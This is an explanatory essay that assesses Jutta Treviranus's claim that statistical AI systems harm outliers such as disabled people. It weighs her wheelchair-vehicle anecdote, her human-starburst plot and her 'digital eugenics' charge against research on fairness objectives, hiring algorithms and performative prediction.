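# Jutta Treviranus on why AI built on averages harms statistical outliers

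## Who Jutta Treviranus is and what she claims

Jutta Treviranus is a professor of design at OCAD University in Toronto and a pioneer of inclusive design, the practice of designing products and services together with people who cannot use existing ones or have trouble doing so. For about a decade she has applied that experience to artificial intelligence. She argues that AI systems fail or harm outliers because the systems reason statistically, and statistics describe people far from the average badly. Outliers are people whose data lie far from most of the data a system uses, and her main example is disabled people. She holds that the harm would persist even if the data represented everyone fairly, whereas many critics of AI blame similar failures on poor data.

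She has worked in the field since 1979. In the second part of *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design*, a 2018 series of posts, she describes some of the people who taught her about design. They include kindergarten children who learned a form of Morse code to talk, because they could reliably control only the timing of one movement. In 1993 she founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre (IDRC), then at the University of Toronto, and she still directs it. OCAD University, in its profile *Jutta Treviranus*, credits her with a design method that Microsoft and other large companies have adopted. She is also principal researcher of We Count, an IDRC project on the bias and barriers that disabled people face in data science, and she chaired the committee behind Canada's standard for accessible and equitable AI.

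In her doctoral thesis, *The three dimensions of inclusive design* (2018), Treviranus recalls arriving at a rural school as an immigrant child who spoke no English. A guidance counsellor doubted her ability to learn and talked about a remedial programme. Within a month she sat a standardised test, and the school moved her into its only class for gifted pupils. She concedes that she has seen first-hand how impersonal measurement can remove bias. Her distrust of statistics began in the late 1980s, when she did research with disabled children who differed so much from one another that she could study them only one at a time. She found that leading journals had little interest in such work.

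Her argument about AI grew out of that experience. In the 2018 posts, Treviranus wrote that the larger the data set behind a design, the more likely the needs of her most unusual users were to disappear in it. By 2020 she had extended the point to machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples. In *We Count*, a talk to a workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, she traced discrimination by such software to several sources. Some people are missing from the data, because they are offline or because analysts discard their records as noise. Human prejudice also gets into labels and training examples. The statistical methods themselves are biased against small minorities and outliers, a problem she called "much more fundamental". She had been alarmed by a trial in which driving models misjudged a friend who propels her wheelchair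 backwards.

At that point she was talking mostly about decisions that machines make about people, such as whether a car proceeds or who gets a job. The spread of generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text and images, added a second worry, about what people themselves write and say. A language model builds a text by predicting likely next words, so writers who use its help tend to move towards common phrasing. In a message to the We Count community, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, Treviranus (2024) asked readers to imagine how this would appeal to a teenager with learning differences who only wants to fit in. In a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), she said that people who speak through a communication device accept the phrase the software offers and lose their own quirky expressions. She said classmates and teachers then become less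 used to difference, and professors start to expect flawless grammar from everyone.

Her evidence for this flattening is anecdotal. In *The AI Magnifying Mirror*, an undated essay on education, Treviranus reports that a popular language model, asked to refine a student's essay on the Black Aesthetic, replaced the cultural references with white, Western notions of beauty. She doesn't name the model or say how many attempts were made. She also overstates her premise when she tells the podcast that AI of every generation runs on statistical reasoning, since engineers wrote many older systems as explicit rules. The description is fair for the systems now in wide use.

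### The human starburst

Treviranus usually explains her whole argument with a scatterplot. She says that for decades she has asked almost everyone she meets what they need to thrive and participate fully in society. She plots the answers as points in many dimensions, with similar needs close together and different needs far apart. The result looks like an exploding star, and she calls it the human starburst. About 80% of the needs crowd into the central 20% of the space. The other 20% are scattered over the remaining 80%, growing further apart towards a jagged edge, and she finds most of the needs of disabled people there.

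She then divides the plot into three concentric zones. In the 2020 talk she said that predictions are highly accurate for people whose needs lie in the middle, inaccurate for those further out and wrong for those at the edge. In *The tyranny of the average*, an article in the Canadian higher education magazine University Affairs, she applies the same zones to any statistical finding about a population. (The article is undated, but she mentions her 45-year career, which suggests about 2024 if counted from 1979.) She says products follow the same pattern because makers save money by serving many similar needs at once, so most products work for people in the middle, less well for those further out and fail for those at the edge.

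It is unclear how much the starburst can prove. On This is HCD, Treviranus called the data set "fairly informal" and "ad hoc", and she does not appear to have published it. Her accounts of its origin also differ. In the thesis, she says she first saw the exploding star in anonymised preference data from two of her projects, Web4All and The Inclusive Learning Exchange, in which people had set up computers and learning materials to suit themselves. She began with numerical preferences, such as audio volume, contrast, speech rate and time needed for a task, and later used text-analysis software to place others, such as captions or spell-checking. She gives no sample size or table of results. Her later accounts mention the open question she asks people she meets. Because she has spent her life in disability work, those people are also an unusual selection.

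The 80/20 split is the weakest part. In an undated essay for the Inclusive Design Research Centre, she equates the starburst with both the normal distribution (the bell curve) and the rule named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found that a fifth of Italians owned four fifths of the land. But Pareto described a very lopsided distribution of property, while the bell curve is symmetrical and contains no 80/20 rule. The share of the plot that 80% of people fill also depends on how many people are plotted. If needs vary on three independent scales, each following a bell curve, 80% of the points lie within about 2.15 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of the centre. With 280 points, the farthest would be roughly 3.7 standard deviations out, and if the plot ends there, the 80% fill 20% of it. With 10,000 points, the farthest lies near 4.6, and the 80% fill only about 10%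 of the space.

With 100 independent scales instead of three, nearly everyone would be between 8 and 12 standard deviations from the centre and practically nobody would be near it, because almost everyone is unusual in something. Real needs are correlated, which weakens the effect, but it still fits rather well with a point that Treviranus takes from the writer Todd Rose in *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design*, that there is no average person.

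The dots stand for needs, but Treviranus often treats them as people. She is more careful in her thesis, where she reports that the outlying needs belong "predominantly, but not exclusively" to people with a recognised disability, and that disabled people's needs as a group covered the whole plot, including the centre. In her later essays, however, "the difficult 20%" are people. Someone who needs an unusual keyboard may still want an ordinary mortgage, and a bank's model could serve that person well.

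The starburst is still useful for showing that rare requirements tend to differ from one another more than common ones do, and that a designer who looks only at the common ones will miss the rare ones. It cannot establish the three zones, because it records what people need and contains no predictions to check for errors.

### Two meanings of statistical discrimination

In *The AI Magnifying Mirror*, Treviranus uses "statistical discrimination" to mean the harm that statistical reasoning itself does to outliers. She distinguishes it from AI bias, which she defines as unfair results that come from unrepresentative data or from human prejudice in labels, proxies (measures that stand in for something harder to observe) and metrics. She argues that AI would still decide against outliers in a world without AI bias, where everyone appeared in the data in proportion to their share of the population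 and no prejudice had affected the labels. She adds that the effect is older than AI, which only applies it more efficiently.

Economists had long used the phrase for something else. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch (2022) explains the usual sense with the example of an employer who knows that more women than men of a certain age leave promising careers for family reasons. The employer therefore hesitates to promote a woman who never thought of leaving. Her complaint is "Don't judge me by my group!" The employer's estimate may be correct for the group and still be unfair to her.

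Both senses describe applying a conclusion drawn from many people to one person it does not fit. The employer judges the woman by the average of women, and could correct the mistake by learning more about her. But an outlier in Treviranus's sense has no such group, and the system judges that person by patterns drawn from everybody else. Further details about the person may not help much if the system's data include nobody comparable.

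The two sides also disagree about how much is wrong with statistics as such. Hinsch thinks that everyone profiles by probability, and that this is not wrong in itself but becomes wrong when it places unreasonable burdens on people. He suggests that computer profiling may protect procedural fairness better than human discretion, since people can inspect a program more easily than an intuition. Treviranus's own school test is a small example in favour of Hinsch's side. She would presumably reply that the test rescued a child who scored well on a scale made for the majority.

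### Why she says disability forms no cluster

Her definition covers both outliers and minorities, which are not always the same. Speakers of a small language are a minority, but because they share that language, their data can form a dense cluster some way from the centre. An outlier has few or no near neighbours. Treviranus places disabled people with the outliers. In the 2020 talk she said that the only data feature they share is distance from the mean, "such that things don't work for you". The qualification matters because billionaires are also far from the mean, yet most services work for them.

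On the podcast she used the saying that if you know one person with a disability, you know one person with a disability. Even people with the same diagnosis can live very differently. Someone blind from birth has different skills and meets different barriers than someone who lost their sight at sixty. Stigma further reduces the available data, because people hide a disability when disclosing it could harm them.

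She therefore criticizes the usual checks on AI. Auditors commonly look for bias by comparing how a system treats a defined group, such as women, with how it treats everyone else. This method needs a group with a clear boundary. If each disabled person is "an N of 1" (a sample of one), as she puts it in *The AI Magnifying Mirror*, no group average will reveal the harm, and auditors will treat each case as an anecdote. Similarly, she told the W3C workshop that removing names from records does little to protect the privacy of someone whose combination of needs is unique.

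Treviranus states the point too absolutely, because whether disability forms a cluster depends on the condition and the task. In her thesis, she observes that researchers study blindness and spinal cord injury more than cerebral palsy, and she attributes this to those conditions being more uniform. Blind people who use screen readers (software that reads a display aloud) share a need that a tester can define and measure, however much they differ otherwise. Her claim is strongest for people with rare or combined impairments, whom a category such as "wheelchair user" describes poorly.

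### The average man and "digital eugenics"

Treviranus traces the habit of measuring people against an average to Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian statistician (she calls him French) who introduced the "average man" and treated him as an ideal. In University Affairs, she quotes Quetelet as saying that a person with all the qualities of the average man would represent "all that is great, good, or beautiful", while departures from the average man's proportions and condition would amount to deformity and disease. She adds that others later used Quetelet's ideas to justify eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children.

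Her harshest charge is that AI is a form of "digital eugenics", by which she means the removal of difference. The phrase appears in the 2024 message and in *The AI Magnifying Mirror*, though on the podcast she hedged it to "in a sense almost" a digital eugenics infrastructure. Her examples are exam-monitoring software that flags unusual behaviour as suspicious, tutoring programs that steer pupils towards a statistical optimum, and hiring and admissions tools that look for copies of past successes.

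The comparison is rhetorical and fits some points better than others. Historical eugenicists sterilised people and kept them from having children, whereas the tools on her list reject applications and smooth out prose. She also simplifies the history. Francis Galton, who coined the word eugenics, adopted Quetelet's curve but thought the average mediocre and wanted more children from the people at the upper end. The comparison does hold for the ranking of human beings on a single scale, with one region marked as desirable. An employer who screens applicants by their likeness to past successes does something similar without any belief about heredity.

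### What AI does for disabled people, and who is to blame

Treviranus wants disabled people to be able to use AI. She calls it "life changing" when it translates visual information, speech, sound or movement into a form that a person can use. For example, software can describe a scene to a blind person, caption speech for a deaf person, or turn gestures into commands for someone with limited control of their hands. She told the We Count community that it makes no sense to be simply for or against AI, and that people need to distinguish between its forms.

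Treviranus argues that even assistive tools work best for users closest to the norm, which widens the gap between disabled people. Once a school has bought the software, its staff assume the barrier is gone and attribute any remaining trouble to the student. Her claim is more convincing for some tools than for others, depending largely on whether the software has to interpret unusual input. A deaf student's distance from the average hardly matters when the software is captioning a lecturer's ordinary speech, but a student with cerebral palsy who dictates to a computer gives it speech unlike most of what it was trained on.

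Treviranus puts the responsibility on people because, she writes, they still design and control AI. She says it is no "machine overlord", though people who want to dominate without being accountable have made it a weapon. She calls AI a magnifying mirror because, in her view, it enlarges the existing habits of majority rule, mass production and ranking on one scale. People could therefore choose differently. She does not ask her students to avoid AI in the meantime. In her classes, she gives everyone an accessible AI tool and has them generate a text, look for its gaps and biases, and rewrite it around whatever they alone can contribute.

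## Why averages can fail outliers, and when more data helps

Treviranus argues that developers train AI systems to do well on average, that adding data does not change this, and that systems trained on the past keep repeating it. Simple examples with invented numbers can test most of this reasoning. In these examples, the harm she describes can happen at every step, but it depends on choices a developer could make differently.

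### Average errors and average people

Suppose a model has to make a yes-or-no judgement about each of 1,000 people, 800 with common needs and 200 on the periphery. Model A judges 95% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly, which is 760 + 120 = 880 people, or 88% overall. Model B judges 88% and 80% correctly, which is 704 + 160 = 864 people, or 86.4%. A developer usually takes the average over everyone as the training objective (the quantity training is meant to improve), and so will choose A. Someone who uses worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the group a system serves least well, will choose B.

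The data in this example represent everyone in proportion, and the labels contain no prejudice. The model with the better average still fails two in five of the people at the edge, so Treviranus is right that proportional representation does not remove the problem. Overrepresenting people at the edge might remove it, because B would have the better average if they made up more than about 26% of the examples. A developer can get the same effect by giving each example from this group more weight.

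The example also assumes that nobody can build a model that does well for both groups. A page on AI risks from the Inclusive Design Research Centre describes AI as "optimized for the average or typical", which confuses an average of errors with an average person. A model that is right about 95% of the central people and 80% of the peripheral ones would score 92%, and the usual objective would select it over both A and B. Averaging hurts outliers when improving accuracy for one group lowers it for the other, perhaps because the model is too simple or was trained on too few examples of the rarer pattern. This does happen. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, list earlier findings of high overall accuracy with low minority accuracy in speech recognition, face recognition and video captioning.

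Worst-group accuracy can also hide failures for some people within a group. Suppose 150 of the 200 peripheral people use the same popular screen reader, and the other 50 each have their own arrangement. Model B could reach its 80% by judging all 150 correctly but only 10 of the other 50. To discover this, the developer would have to identify those 50 in advance, although they share nothing except being unusual. A single judgement of one person is either right or wrong, so only repeated judgements would show whether she had bad luck or the system always fails her.

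Trewin (2018), then an accessibility researcher at IBM, describes a more realistic case in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*. Software picks 20 people to interview from 1,000 job applicants, 50 of them disabled. If one of the 20 is disabled, the shortlist has the same proportion of disabled people as the applicants and passes the usual test of group fairness. But suppose five applicants use screen readers or magnifiers that work badly with the online test. They take longer, and the software may reject all five. Trewin considers it impractical to test every subgroup, because there are rarely enough people in each. An alternative is to check that applicants with similar experience and test scores have similar chances. Even a very unusual person may be similar to others on those measures, provided that disability doesn't distort them, as it would the time taken.

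Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a distributionally robust optimisation method that needs no group labels. During training, it gives extra weight to the examples the model handles worst, and they prove that it limits the error for every group above a chosen minimum size. The method has to guard against other possible mixtures of people, up to a distance of (1/α − 1)² from the real one, where α is the smallest group's share. That distance is 16 for a group of 20%, 9,801 for 1%, and almost a million for one person in a thousand. At that point the developer is training the model on its few worst errors, some of which will be faulty records. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that bad data planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority. Their guarantee therefore offers little to a person who resembles nobody, the case Treviranus cares about most.

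### More data, more confidence

Treviranus says that extra data can make a system more confidently wrong. For example, a simple predictor might estimate the chance that a wheelchair user will move forward as (forward cases + 1) / (all cases + 2), where the added numbers prevent certainty on little evidence. After ten forward movements in ten cases, the estimate is 11/12, or about 92%. After 999 in 1,000, it is 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%, even though the larger data set includes someone who went backwards. For a person like Treviranus's friend, who propels her chair backwards, the prediction is wrong both times and more confident the second time.

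The 99.8% estimate is accurate for wheelchair users in general, but it is a poor guide to this woman because the predictor has no information about her except that she uses a wheelchair. Oversampling barely helps. With ten backward cases in 1,000, the estimate is still 98.9%. A developer would have to make backward cases half the data to bring the estimate down to 50%, and that would spoil the predictions for everyone else.

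Now suppose the predictor also registers which way the chair is moving, and keeps a separate count for chairs already rolling backwards. One earlier case of a chair that kept going backwards lowers the estimate for forward movement to 1/3, and twenty such cases lower it to 1/22, or about 5%. Here a little data about rare people helps a great deal. People without that information also misjudge Treviranus's friend. She told This is HCD that those who meet her friend in an intersection often think the friend has lost control and try to push her back. A designer who had never met anyone like this friend could easily leave the direction of the chair out of the model.

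The decision rule matters as well. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates the standard result that a decision-maker should go ahead only when the probability of success is above a break-even point, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, a car should proceed only when the chance of safe passage is at least 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99%. The crude predictor leaves a 0.2% risk of collision. Counting a needless stop as 1, proceeding has an expected harm of 20 (0.2% × 10,000), against about 1 for stopping, so the car stops. This results in 999 needless stops for every 1,000 wheelchair users.

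A high penalty for collisions protects unusual people only up to a certain degree of rarity. If only one wheelchair user in 100,000 moved backwards, a large enough data set would bring the estimated risk below 0.01%, and the car would drive on. To protect someone that rare, the car needs better information about the person in front of it.

In the wheelchair example, the fault lies in the features (the information the model receives) and the decision rule, while in the example of the two models it lies in the training objective. None of these faults is inherent in statistics. Treviranus is right that representative data alone would not fix them, but she goes too far when she says that AI based on statistical reasoning would decide against outliers no matter what data it had.

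Sometimes more data helps. Trewin recalls that prominent face-analysis systems made far more errors on black women than on white men, and that IBM cut the disparity in its own system about tenfold by balancing the training data. Black women are a large group, so extra examples of some helped with the rest. Trewin expects balancing to help disabled people less, because disability takes so many forms and degrees, and adds that "there will always be outlier individuals".

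Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, doubts that anyone could collect representative disability data. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), she points out that the subgroups are small, disability depends on a person's surroundings as well as their body, and disabled people often have good reasons to withhold information. Treviranus makes the stronger claim that even complete data would fail. Duell-Piening's objection is easier to defend because it concerns the data people can gather, though she gives no measurements either.

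### Copying past success

Treviranus's main example of a harmful objective is hiring. She told This is HCD that hiring tools look for the traits, productivity and cultural fit of a firm's best past employees. The people hiring then add their own preferences, such as a favourite university. The firm ends up with "clones" of its existing staff, a monoculture that copes badly with change. She says admissions software does the same to universities when it is used to select the "best and brightest".

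Some economists share her diagnosis. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, write that modern hiring algorithms are "designed solely for exploitation", meaning that they select from groups with a proven record and never try others to learn how good they are. The researchers' own résumé-screening algorithm gives an "exploration bonus" to the candidates the firm knows least about, according to MIT Sloan. The trade publication HR Dive mentions an unusual college major and a unique work history as possible reasons for the bonus.

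In a simplified example, a firm is comparing two candidates. It has seen 1,000 applicants similar to the first, and 60% of them did well. It has seen only four similar to the second, and two did well. An ordinary tool ranks the first candidate higher, at 60% against 50%. But the second estimate is far less certain. Its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 25 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the first. If the firm adds the standard error to each score as a bonus, the second candidate ranks higher, at 75 against 61.5.

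Li and colleagues conclude that such algorithms could be both more efficient and more equitable. They also found that exploration helped an algorithm keep up with simulated changes in applicants' potential, which gives some support to Treviranus's point about adaptability. Because the bonus comes from a statistical calculation, the findings are also evidence against her view that statistical reasoning must favour the majority. However, the bonus may do less for true outliers, because a firm that tries out an unusual candidate learns something useful about future applicants only if some of them resemble her.

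Software trained on biased decisions doesn't always reproduce the bias either. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, modelled software that learns from human hiring decisions. He found that it can remove the humans' bias if their decisions were noisy enough, but otherwise codifies or worsens it. Inconsistent recruiters let in some candidates whom they would normally reject, and the software can learn from how those people performed. A firm that has never employed anyone with a particular impairment has no such hires for the software to learn from.

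Treviranus also says that many small decisions against a person add up to "harm by a thousand cuts". Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 40% of suitable peripheral applicants, as model A does. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is about 0.01%. If all ten use the same model and it treats an applicant the same way each time, the chance is 40%. Human recruiters may be just as prejudiced on average, but they differ from one another, which can help an applicant.

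### When a model changes its own data

Gaps can also widen over time, because people stop using a system that serves them badly and drop out of the data for the next version. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), two groups of equal size began with similar accuracy. One group lost a few users by chance, the retrained model served that group slightly worse, and after 500 rounds the group had almost vanished from the data.

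They also asked 1,000 online workers to try text-prediction systems on tweets in African-American or standard American English, and used their answers to simulate what would happen over time. The robust method raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The other group lost only a little. But Hashimoto and colleagues called the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people it treats as a minority may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

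In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a developer must choose one number for all users, though the right number is 1 for 70% of them and 0 for the other 30%. Choosing 0.7 minimises the average squared error, but leaves an error of 0.09 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority. In each round, the minority's share of the users falls by a tenth of the difference between the two errors. If the developer refits the number to the remaining users each time, the minority shrinks from 30% to 26%, then to 21%, and is gone by the sixth round. Jin and colleagues also found the remedies less dependable than earlier researchers had, because standard fairness corrections, including robust optimisation, can prevent such a system from settling down. They propose corrections that avoid this.

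A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), cites further work in which a model trained to be fair became unfair once its own predictions had shifted the data. But in a model by Valdrighi and colleagues, where a lender's decisions change its applicants' credit scores, a fairer policy can later cost the lender less as well if loans to disadvantaged applicants raise their scores enough. Using American credit-score data and assuming that rejecting an applicant costs the lender nothing, they found that some policies with a small weight on fairness were worse overall than fairer ones. They also warn that lenders who count only prediction errors can see their results improve because applicants have become less likely to repay.

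Treviranus's vicious circle is therefore possible but not inevitable. But all these models describe groups that grow, shrink or change, and they offer little information about a person with no near neighbours. Such a person gets poor predictions from the first round, and there are few similar users who could leave as the model is retrained.

### Is AI only a "statistical replicator"?

Treviranus's argument assumes that AI reproduces the past. In University Affairs, Treviranus calls it "a statistical replicator", and *The AI Magnifying Mirror* describes it as a power tool for doing "the things we have done before" more efficiently. If that were all AI could do, it would always favour the typical.

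But a language model estimates the next word from the text before it, not from one global average, so an unusual context can make an unusual continuation likely. If a prompt explains that a woman always propels her wheelchair backwards, that changes the most probable description of how she crosses a road. Developers also train models by rewarding success at a task, whether or not the solution resembles anything people have written.

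A system built on statistics can evidently produce results that are new and atypical. In October 2026 an internal Claude model, working without human input, found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with up to three terms each. Anthropic published the algorithm that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that every method for this problem needs exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI had also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. Nobody had published such an algorithm before, so the models could not have copied it.

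Much of Treviranus's case still holds. A proof is correct or incorrect however odd it looks, so developers have a goal that does not depend on popularity, whereas a hiring tool usually has only a record of who did well at the firm before. A model can also be brilliant at mathematics and still misunderstand a speaker with cerebral palsy, because producing original work is different from interpreting unusual input accurately. It also remains plausible that a model pulls writers towards common phrasing when they give it little context and accept its first suggestion. However, the inference from "statistical" to "typical" fails, and Treviranus does not hold to it consistently herself, since she writes in University Affairs that people can redesign AI to look for missing perspectives.

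### How crowded is the centre?

A middle defined by many traits can be nearly empty, even though Treviranus's human starburst shows most needs clustered in a dense middle. If ten traits are independent and 30% of people are in the middle range on each, about 6 people in a million are in the middle range on all ten (0.3¹⁰).

Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, showed something similar with real bodies. He took ten measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel and counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, roughly the middle 30%. Of the 1,055 men of average height, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of those had average sleeve length. Two men remained after nine measurements, and none remained after the tenth. Because body measurements are related, the numbers fell more slowly than they would for independent traits.

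Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, with a slightly wider range counted as average. Three of 6,068 military personnel, all men, were average on all ten measures, and none of 2,391 civilians were.

These findings are evidence against a crowded centre if the starburst plots graded traits such as preferred volume or speech rate. They are weaker evidence if it plots needs that most people don't have. If ten independent needs, such as captions or a ramp, were each shared by 2% of the population, about 82% of people would have none of them and would sit together at the centre, close to Treviranus's 80%. Another 17% would have exactly one need, which they would share with many others, and fewer than 2% would have more than one. With fifty such needs, only about 36% of people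 would have none, so the size of the crowd at the centre depends on which needs she counts and how many.

An AI system can work well for most people even when hardly anyone is average. It needs enough cases that resemble each person in the features that matter for the task, but that person can be far from the mean in other features. The distance from the average that Treviranus describes is therefore a rough proxy for the more precise risk of having few comparable people in the data.

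Daniels still supported using statistics in design, but he told designers to work from the range of human measurements instead of the mean. He gave the example of a doorway. If it is high enough for a man of 6 feet 1 inch, 95% of the airmen can walk through without hitting their heads.

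## What tests and studies of AI systems show about outliers

Treviranus's best-known evidence comes from her test of models that guide automated vehicles. She showed them a recording of a friend who pushes herself backwards through intersections in her wheelchair, and every model chose to proceed. The developers told her the models were immature and needed more data about people in wheelchairs. After they added that data, she tested the models again, and they made the same choice with greater confidence.

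Treviranus does not appear to have published a protocol for the test, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Her accounts leave out how many models she tried, who built them and how much their confidence rose. She dated the test to 2015 in her 2020 talk, but to 2013 on This is HCD in 2026, where she said that the ministry of transportation had asked for it. She also said there that some developers had even oversampled wheelchair users, and that people often retell the story inaccurately.

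The friend appears earlier, in Treviranus's 2017 article for transport professionals, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* There the friend is a man called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself along with his feet, faster than most pedestrians. Treviranus wrote that machines were unlikely to understand Adam any better than strangers do. She described this as a future danger and did not mention a test, although both of the dates she later gave for her test are before the article. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper that Treviranus co-wrote, also mentions the backwards wheelchair user but no test. There may be innocent explanations. The developers could have asked for confidentiality, and Treviranus could have changed the name and sex to protect her friend's privacy.

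The 2017 article also gives a different cause, which is that unusual records are removed as noise. In that case the data is missing, whereas in the later story the developers supply plenty of wheelchair data and the models learn the wrong pattern from it.

### What the wheelchair test can show

A single failure refutes a claim that a system is safe for everyone, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen. In this case, it is also hard to tell why the models failed.

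Treviranus inferred the reason. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2018 essay in which she wrote "I can only presume" that the models had relied on the average behaviour of wheelchairs. By 2020 she was stating this as a fact. Her guess is reasonable, because a predictor that merely counts earlier cases would behave this way. But the 2018 essay also reports that the developers said the first models could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. If the developers were right, the first failure happened because the models did not recognise the wheelchair user, and only the second could have come from a wrong prediction about which way wheelchairs move.

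Treviranus could have helped to isolate the cause by also showing the models the same friend crossing at the same place and speed, but facing forwards. If they had stopped for her then, the direction of travel would be the likely cause, but if they had still proceeded, they may have been bad at handling wheelchair users in general. It also matters whether the models saw video or a single image, because a still picture of someone facing away from the road contains little information about which way she is moving. Treviranus calls the material a "capture", which could mean either.

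The retest does not settle her larger claim either, because she never says that any of the added data showed people travelling backwards. As she tells it, more data about typical wheelchair users did not help an untypical one. A test of whether representative data would fail too would have to include backwards travellers in the training data in at least their true proportion, then try the models on others who move that way.

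She also goes too far in saying that the vehicles would have run her friend over. Moura (2022) points out in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* that such vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and that not every sensor depends on an algorithm. So a complete vehicle might have braked for an object it could not identify. The models are also more than ten years old. Treviranus conceded on the podcast that the technology has progressed but said, without citing a newer test, that developers still haven't solved this problem.

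In the 2017 article, Treviranus announced a "race to the edge", in which universities and colleges would write secret tests built around atypical people and requests, and developers would enter their systems. The race was to begin that October, with public results. She did not mention any results in her 2020 talk.

### How the anecdote became a finding

Other writers have made the test sound like stronger evidence than it is. Moura, writing for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, rightly calls it anecdotal, but he adds that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person. Treviranus did not say this in 2020 or 2026. He may have been thinking of the developers' remark about immature models.

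Whittaker and colleagues retell the story and draw a stronger conclusion: "No amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem." One unpublished test cannot support that claim. Elsewhere they make the more careful claim that a pedestrian detector trained without wheelchair users would probably miss them.

Seven years later, *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) cites the same report for the statement that studies have shown vehicle control systems often struggle to recognise wheelchair users. The statement may well be true, but the report's passages on vehicles contain no detection rates, only Treviranus's anecdote, an account of a fatal crash and some sensible reasoning about missing data.

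### The crash in Arizona and other evidence from the road

In 2018 a self-driving Uber in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Whittaker and colleagues quote a press account of the official investigation, according to which the system classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched several more times before settling on a bicycle. It also could not recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks.

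The crash shows how badly a system can fail when a person does not fit its categories. It is weak evidence about how systems treat rare cases, though, because the designers had left out a common one: people often cross roads away from crosswalks, and many of them push bicycles. Whittaker and colleagues ask whether the system would also have misclassified people in wheelchairs, but they do not answer the question.

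To measure human attention, Ibrahimi and colleagues tracked the gaze of 1,272 people online as they looked at scenes about autonomous vehicles, and also surveyed them. Participants consistently overlooked people with reduced mobility more than other demographic groups, even though they broadly endorsed fairness and diversity as values. A laboratory experiment with data scientists supported the result.

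That could affect AI if inattentive people label the training images. The disability scholar Karen Nakamura, whom Whittaker and colleagues quote, suspects that the people who train vision systems themselves misrecognise wheelchair users. In Treviranus's terms this would be AI bias, because the mistake would come from human labels. But the experiment does not show that this happens, because someone who glances past a wheelchair user in a street scene might still label her correctly when paid to label everyone.

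*Outlier bias*, a conference abstract about software that classifies curb ramps, comes closer to Treviranus's distinctive claim. It argues that critics of AI focus on systematic errors and overlook the harm done when a machine cannot handle context, individuality and exceptions. The abstract treats these failures as non-systematic, whereas Treviranus believes they lean towards the average. Her own test fits her view better, since all the models made the same mistake.

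### Speech, text and paid work

The case for more data is strongest in speech recognition. Whittaker and colleagues mention that smart assistants fail to recognise the speech of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually weakens the muscles. Developers can train their systems on recordings of people who speak in similar ways. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects recordings from disabled people for this purpose. Training on such recordings reduces errors, so part of the harm came from missing data.

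A developer can also tune a speech recogniser to one speaker. This matters for Treviranus's argument because the speakers supply their own data and do not need anyone else to sound like them. Tuning is less useful to people who tire quickly when recording or whose speech keeps changing as a disease progresses.

Specialised models also carry a risk. Trewin and colleagues accept that software might detect a stutter to pass the recording to a more accurate speech recogniser, but they warn that an employer who used the same detector to assess applicants could be breaking the law.

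With written text, the problem is more often prejudice in the data. Whittaker and colleagues cite work by Hutchinson and colleagues, who found that a model for moderating conversations rated texts as more toxic when they mentioned disability, and that a model for judging whether a text is positive or negative rated them as more negative. A tester can check for this by scoring the same sentence with and without the mention. So ordinary checks for bias do detect some of the harm to disabled people, even if disabled people don't form a cluster.

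On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for money, some disabled workers have had their work rejected because they were slower than average. Speed is used there to catch spammers. Even if the data included slow, honest workers in their true proportion, a rule that rejected the slowest 2% would still exclude them.

Representative data would not prevent the rejection of slow workers, as Treviranus predicts. But speed is a proxy for honesty here, and she counts bad proxies as AI bias, which she wants to distinguish from statistical discrimination. A client who checked the quality of the work would have no reason to reject a slow worker who did it well. To isolate statistical discrimination, a researcher would have to show that outliers still did worse when the data were representative, the labels fair and the measure valid. None of the cases here meets all those conditions.

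### Hiring tools and benefits

Software that learns from human employers' decisions can learn their bias against disabled applicants. Trewin and colleagues cite a field study by Ameri and colleagues (2018) in which cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses, though neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. At that rate, applicants who would otherwise get 20 positive responses would get about 15 after disclosing.

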